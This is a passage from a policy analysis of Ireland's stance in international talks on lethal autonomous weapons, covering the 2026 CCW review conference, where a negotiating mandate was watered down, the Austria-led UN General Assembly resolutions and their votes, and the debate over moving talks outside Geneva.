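Russia also argues that the rules of procedure give "non-governmental entities" no automatic right to speak in plenary meetings. It counts regional organisations among these entities, so the argument applies to the EU as well as the ICRC and campaign groups. Russia said observers had abused their chance to speak in 2022 and 2023 by making political accusations against states, and that EU countries had since reacted badly to a proposed compromise.

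For the preparatory committee, Russia agreed to let observers speak after the member states, provided that they kept to their own field and accused nobody. Russia said its agreement to the rules of procedure would be void if they did not. The chair replied that hearing states first was long-established practice. The EU therefore spoke after every member state that wanted the floor, and the chair asked it to finish when it exceeded its five minutes. Ireland had aligned itself with the EU's speech before the EU delivered it.

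Ireland takes the opposite view on observers, and told the committee that it strongly supports "inclusive participation", including by civil society. Disputes over procedure, such as the order of speakers, matter because they use up meeting time, which helps states that want to prevent negotiations. Procedural disputes had already taken up the members' meeting of November 2025.

### The November 2026 review conference

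On 22 October, 50 states including Ireland, France and Germany called on the conference to agree a strict negotiating mandate. An Ireland-led group proposed that experts negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. Britain did not join, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. Ireland, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had also proposed negotiations before the conference opened. All but Panama had signed the joint paper of 2020.

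The conference was due to run from 16 to 20 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By mid-week many states supported a treaty, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Ireland's timetable was less popular. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, wrote that a clear majority backed a slower plan to finish a protocol by 2028, and that about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline.

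Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and is hardly neutral about who was to blame. But the newsletter gives the fullest account of how the mandate shrank:

- Early in the week, the proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- By Friday afternoon it was to negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
- During the night this became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol", and then the presumption went too.
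- At about two in the morning, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could also be seen as falling short.

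Most accounts describe Russia as the main obstructor. On the Friday, Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) both reported Russian delay. The United States' role is less clear. Løvold blames it as much as Russia, but Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) reports that diplomats told the Guardian the Americans had been looking for a text everyone could accept, while Russia was filibustering. The United States was still reluctant to accept a binding treaty and had suggested taking five years to work out a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch answered that states can negotiate a whole treaty in 15 months.

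The same summary lists France and Germany among the countries that resisted a new law and preferred a non-binding agreement. This seems inconsistent with their support for the October call and with the summary's remark that European states were willing to accept a new protocol. Perhaps they were ready to negotiate a protocol but would have settled for a declaration. They had been able to side with Ireland for a year without saying which they wanted, because the phrase "an instrument" could mean either.

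### Treaty, no treaty or something between

The new mandate goes further than the rollover Ireland rejected, because it asks the expert group to elaborate an instrument rather than formulate elements of one. The change of verb may also matter less than the campaigners fear. In 2019 the General Assembly, acting on a Russian draft, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the convention was adopted five years later. But that committee's mandate specified a convention, while the Geneva conference removed the words that would have specified what kind of instrument the expert group was to write.

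Norway and Switzerland would say that states don't entirely have to choose between a treaty and no treaty, since a single package can hold both binding rules and voluntary guidance. Protocol V to the Convention, on explosive remnants of war, is a good precedent. It is a binding text with an annex of voluntary best practice, and it grew out of a 2002 mandate to negotiate "an instrument". A mixed package could suit Ireland well, because much of what Ireland wants on testing, training and data would be easier to agree as guidance than as law.

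The weakness of the argument became clear on the last night in Geneva. A mixture of binding and non-binding measures is useful to Ireland only if something guarantees the binding part, and the proposal was weakened from a protocol to the mixed formula and then to an instrument of unsettled legal status. Ireland and its partners can still try to restore the binding part before 2028, but they will need Russia's consent. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said in November that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

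## The General Assembly resolutions and Ireland's alignment with Austria

Russia has no veto in the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote. Decisions need a simple majority, except for some important questions that need two-thirds of the votes. The resolutions on autonomous weapons have easily passed two-thirds. Contested votes are routine. According to the United Nations, the First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted 63 texts in autumn 2025, 49 of them by recorded vote. The full Assembly then votes on each text again, usually in December.

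The General Assembly can request a report, hold meetings, or convene a conference to negotiate a treaty and then adopt the result, but the treaty binds only the states that choose to join it. The resolutions that Austria has led since 2023 have produced a report and a round of meetings, but no treaty negotiations.

### The statement by 70 states

Austria's *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) preceded the resolutions. Austria's delegate read it to the First Committee on 21 October. The 70 states that backed it included Ireland and every other EU member except Poland, as well as the United States and Britain.

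The 70 states said that views in Geneva were converging on the two-tier approach, and they saw an urgent need for "appropriate rules and measures, such as principles, good practices, limitations and constraints". A code of conduct could meet that description. Ireland had already gone further that year when it signed a paper with 22 other states and committed itself to work for a ban.

Article 36's *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons* explains how Austria attracted so many signatures. The joint statement's drafters left open whether the outcome had to be a legal instrument and whether the Convention was the only place to negotiate one. Article 36 cared more about who signed than about the wording, because governments that wanted a treaty had signed alongside NATO members that had avoided the idea.

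### The resolutions of 2023 and 2024

A year later, Austria, Ireland and 25 other states tabled the first draft resolution on the subject. A week earlier, on 5 October 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had called for a binding treaty by 2026. The sponsors did not ask the Assembly to repeat that call. In resolution 78/241, the Assembly stressed the urgent need to address the weapons, "in particular through" the expert group, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on the problem and on the role of humans in the use of force. It also asked him to invite views from the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and industry, and to report the following year.

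The Assembly adopted the resolution on 22 December 2023 by 152 votes to 4 (Belarus, India, Mali and Russia), with 11 abstentions. According to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), Russia's delegate had told the committee that the text sought to undermine what states had built under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. That claim is hard to reconcile with the resolution's wording, which points states to the convention's expert group first. Russia may have feared that a second forum, however modest, would make it easier for states to abandon the first.

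Ireland responded to the Secretary-General's request in May 2024 with a submission setting out its two-tier scheme. The report that followed recorded governments' positions for the Assembly, but the Secretary-General could not settle their differences.

Ireland also co-sponsored the second resolution, 79/62, which the Assembly adopted on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed it. This time the Assembly created a small forum of its own, which *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) said was planned as informal talks in New York in 2025, open to governments and non-governmental organisations.

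The sponsors had wanted a broader resolution. Stop Killer Robots complained that a few "highly-militarised states" had demanded changes that greatly reduced the resolution's scope, and concluded that the subject needed a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none". But those states had won their changes in the General Assembly, where no single state can block a resolution. The sponsors still made concessions there, since a sponsor who wants 160 votes rather than 100 has to bargain.

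The New York talks took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. Any UN member could attend, including the third or so that do not belong to the Convention. Austria (2025) called the meeting "an important bridge" between the Assembly and Geneva and used it to raise subjects that the expert group had barely covered. It warned that terrorists or criminal organisations might acquire the weapons, and that machines on opposing sides might react to each other and escalate a clash before people could calm it down. Austria also asked which human rights concerns would remain if the Convention's members agreed on a two-tier instrument. Ireland had raised the related problem of police use in 2014.

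### The 2025 resolution and the 2026 vote

In October 2025 Ireland again joined Austria in tabling a draft, A/C.1/80/L.41. Its main request was that the Convention's members work towards completing the expert group's elements for an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". The requests in the 2023 resolution included no reference to negotiations.

The 2025 draft stopped well short of demanding a treaty. It noted the Secretary-General's calls for a binding instrument without endorsing them. It encouraged further exchanges between states but set no dates for another round in New York. It also reaffirmed that any weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law "must not be used". Ireland has gone further since 2023, saying that weapons without human control must not be developed or deployed either.

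The First Committee adopted the draft on 6 November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/57 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Russia and the United States voted against it. The United States had signed the 2022 statement, so Austria had lost its most powerful early supporter.

Small changes in these vote totals mean little. Support rose by eight votes between the committee vote and the full Assembly vote less than four weeks later, more likely because attendance changed than because states changed their positions.

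In 2026, 163 states supported the resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. This was presumably the First Committee's autumn vote. If so, support had grown by seven states since the committee's vote the previous year. Ireland had co-sponsored all three earlier resolutions and probably co-sponsored this one, but this is unconfirmed. Any vote in the full Assembly, which had dealt with the previous two resolutions in early December, is also unconfirmed.

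### Who put their names to the drafts

Co-sponsoring a resolution shows more commitment than only voting for it, and since 2023 far fewer EU governments have co-sponsored than have voted in favour. The table separates the states that co-sponsored each draft when Austria submitted it from those that joined later.

| Year | States on the draft when tabled | EU members among them | States that joined later | EU members among them | Full Assembly vote (for, against, abstaining) |
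|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 27 | 10 | 16 | 5 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 21 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 164, 6, 7 |

The ten EU members that sponsored the 2023 draft were Austria, Belgium, Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Malta and the Netherlands. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Malta were the only EU sponsors when Austria tabled the 2024 draft, and Croatia and Cyprus joined before the vote. The initial four EU sponsors were the same in 2025, and none of the ten later sponsors was an EU member.

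The lists do not show why the other states are absent, and a missing name is not a sign of opposition. Germany was not listed on the 2025 draft, but a month earlier it had signed the joint statement in Geneva that called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

New sponsors from other regions partly offset the loss, with Brazil joining in 2024 and Cuba and Venezuela in 2025. Most sponsors are therefore now outside the EU, and Ireland is one of only four EU members that have sponsored every draft from the day Austria tabled it.

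### Austria leads and Ireland supports

In New York, Austria gathered the signatures for the 2022 statement, which Ireland signed, and read it out. In 2025 Austria introduced the draft resolution on behalf of Ireland and the other sponsors. Ireland has thanked Austria for its leadership but has not led a resolution on autonomous weapons itself.

Austria also hosted the largest conference yet on the subject, in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024. More than 1,000 people attended, including delegates from 144 states. Alexander Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister, compared the moment to the one faced by Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. In its reply to the Secretary-General that year, Austria backed the aim of concluding a treaty by 2026 and said any further delay would reduce the treaty's impact.

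Austria wrote a chair's summary of the expert discussions in Vienna, without negotiating the text with other states, and invited governments to associate themselves with it. Ireland was one of 40 that did so, fewer than a third of the states that attended. The summary covers human control, accountability and ethical concerns about human dignity. By endorsing it, Ireland gave political support to arguments that Austria takes further than Ireland does on what a ban should cover.

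Austria's government also has firm support at home. In April 2024, all parties in parliament backed a motion for a treaty. On 30 November 2026, nine days after the review conference in Geneva ended, the parliament's foreign affairs committee voted unanimously for a ban on autonomous weapons, according to APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (2026). The committee meant to strengthen the foreign ministry's position. In Ireland, by contrast, senators were pressing in the summer of 2026 for a bill that the government considered premature.

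Ireland has left the lead to Austria in New York, evidently by choice, since in Geneva it led the group that proposed finishing a protocol in 2027. Civilsdaily, an Indian exam-preparation site, reports a campaign group's claim that Brazil, Ireland and Norway were leading the effort to open negotiations that November. The report is second-hand, but it is consistent with the joint statement the three countries drafted for the expert group's last session.

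### The European Union's more cautious line

Ireland made its clearest recent statement in New York during the First Committee's debate on conventional weapons in October 2025. It called for "urgent progress on a legally binding instrument" and said the rolling text was good enough for negotiations to start. It also said it was pleased to co-sponsor Austria's draft.

Ireland had opened the same speech by aligning itself with the EU, whose position was much weaker. The EU's *Statement on Conventional Weapons* said the two-tier approach "offers a path" towards the "possible prohibition and regulation" of autonomous weapons. The EU welcomed the expert group's work on an instrument "without prejudging its nature", but did not call for a treaty. It wanted people to keep "context-appropriate" judgment and control over the weapons, and asked the major military powers to engage constructively.

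Ireland could join the EU statement and call for a treaty in its own speech without contradicting itself, because the statement has to suit all 27 members and does not prevent any of them from asking for more in their own name. The Irish speech is the better guide to Irish policy, since Ireland alone decided what to put in it. Austria is also bound to the EU statement and also demands a treaty in its national speeches.

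The EU's position on where to negotiate is more awkward for Ireland. In a statement that Ireland endorsed, the EU called the Convention "the relevant international forum" and expected it to deliver concrete results by the end of 2026. This does not rule out another forum, but an Irish proposal to negotiate elsewhere would seem inconsistent with the statement, which said of the New York consultations only that they had taken place. Ireland could argue that the Convention did not deliver by the EU's deadline, although other members might reply that the report of September 2026 was a concrete result.

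### Geneva or another forum

Ireland has described other initiatives on autonomous weapons as complementing the expert group's work rather than replacing it. In September 2025 it also joined the statement whose signatories said they were ready for "negotiations within the CCW" (quoted by Automated Decision Research). This was a practical choice at the time, because the rolling text was already in Geneva and the Convention's members had a review conference coming up that could turn it into a protocol. Even Stop Killer Robots (2026) argued in August for a protocol to the Convention, with other procedures in reserve if consensus failed.

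In 2022, Article 36 had already called a meaningful formal outcome in the Convention "impossible" and urged states to choose in 2023 between a free-standing process and one with a UN mandate. States chose neither. The prediction was too pessimistic about the talks, since the expert group agreed on a report in 2026, but the Convention has not yet produced a binding treaty.

The main objection to leaving is that a treaty without the leading military powers would achieve little, a concern Ireland's foreign minister shared in 2019. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA (2026) reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* that opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia, had weakened the outcome of the 2026 conference. If these countries would not accept binding rules in a forum where they had a veto, they would be unlikely to join a treaty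 written without them, and the states that did join would give up weapons that their likely enemies kept.

Supporters of a separate treaty respond by citing the ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave many of them unexploded. States at the Convention's 2006 review conference failed to agree to negotiate on these weapons, and Norway started a separate process within months. Governments adopted the treaty in Dublin in May 2008, without the United States, Russia or China.

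In 2025 Ireland said that the treaty banning cluster munitions had 112 members and that they had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by 2023. The treaty may also have influenced countries outside it. The last American manufacturer of cluster munitions announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, though the treaty did not bind the United States.

The record also supports the objection. In the same speech, Ireland deplored the use of cluster munitions in Myanmar, Syria and Ukraine, and cited 314 recorded casualties, all civilians, in nine countries in 2024. The United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2025. A ban that the main users reject can lead its members to give up the weapons and can stigmatize their use, but it does not reliably stop a country at war from using them.

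Autonomous weapons would be a harder case because members would find it difficult to check each other's compliance. A government can count its cluster munitions and show that it has destroyed them, but an autonomous mode may be only software, which a government could remove and later reinstall. But many of the rules Ireland wants concern how armies use a weapon, and a group of willing states could adopt those for their own forces without waiting for Russia.

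The General Assembly offers a third route, and Ireland and Austria have taken it together before. In 2016 they helped lead a resolution to open negotiations on a ban on nuclear weapons. The resolution passed by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions. Governments adopted the resulting treaty in July 2017, and no country with nuclear weapons has joined it. The 98 states that backed a binding instrument on autonomous weapons in November 2026 might not all vote to move the talks out of Geneva.

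Ireland does not appear to have proposed either route for autonomous weapons. In its October 2025 speech, it mentioned no forum for negotiations other than the Convention, and a year later it proposed a timetable for the Convention's members to adopt a protocol. Ireland hosted the conference that completed the cluster munitions treaty, but it has not offered to host one on autonomous weapons.
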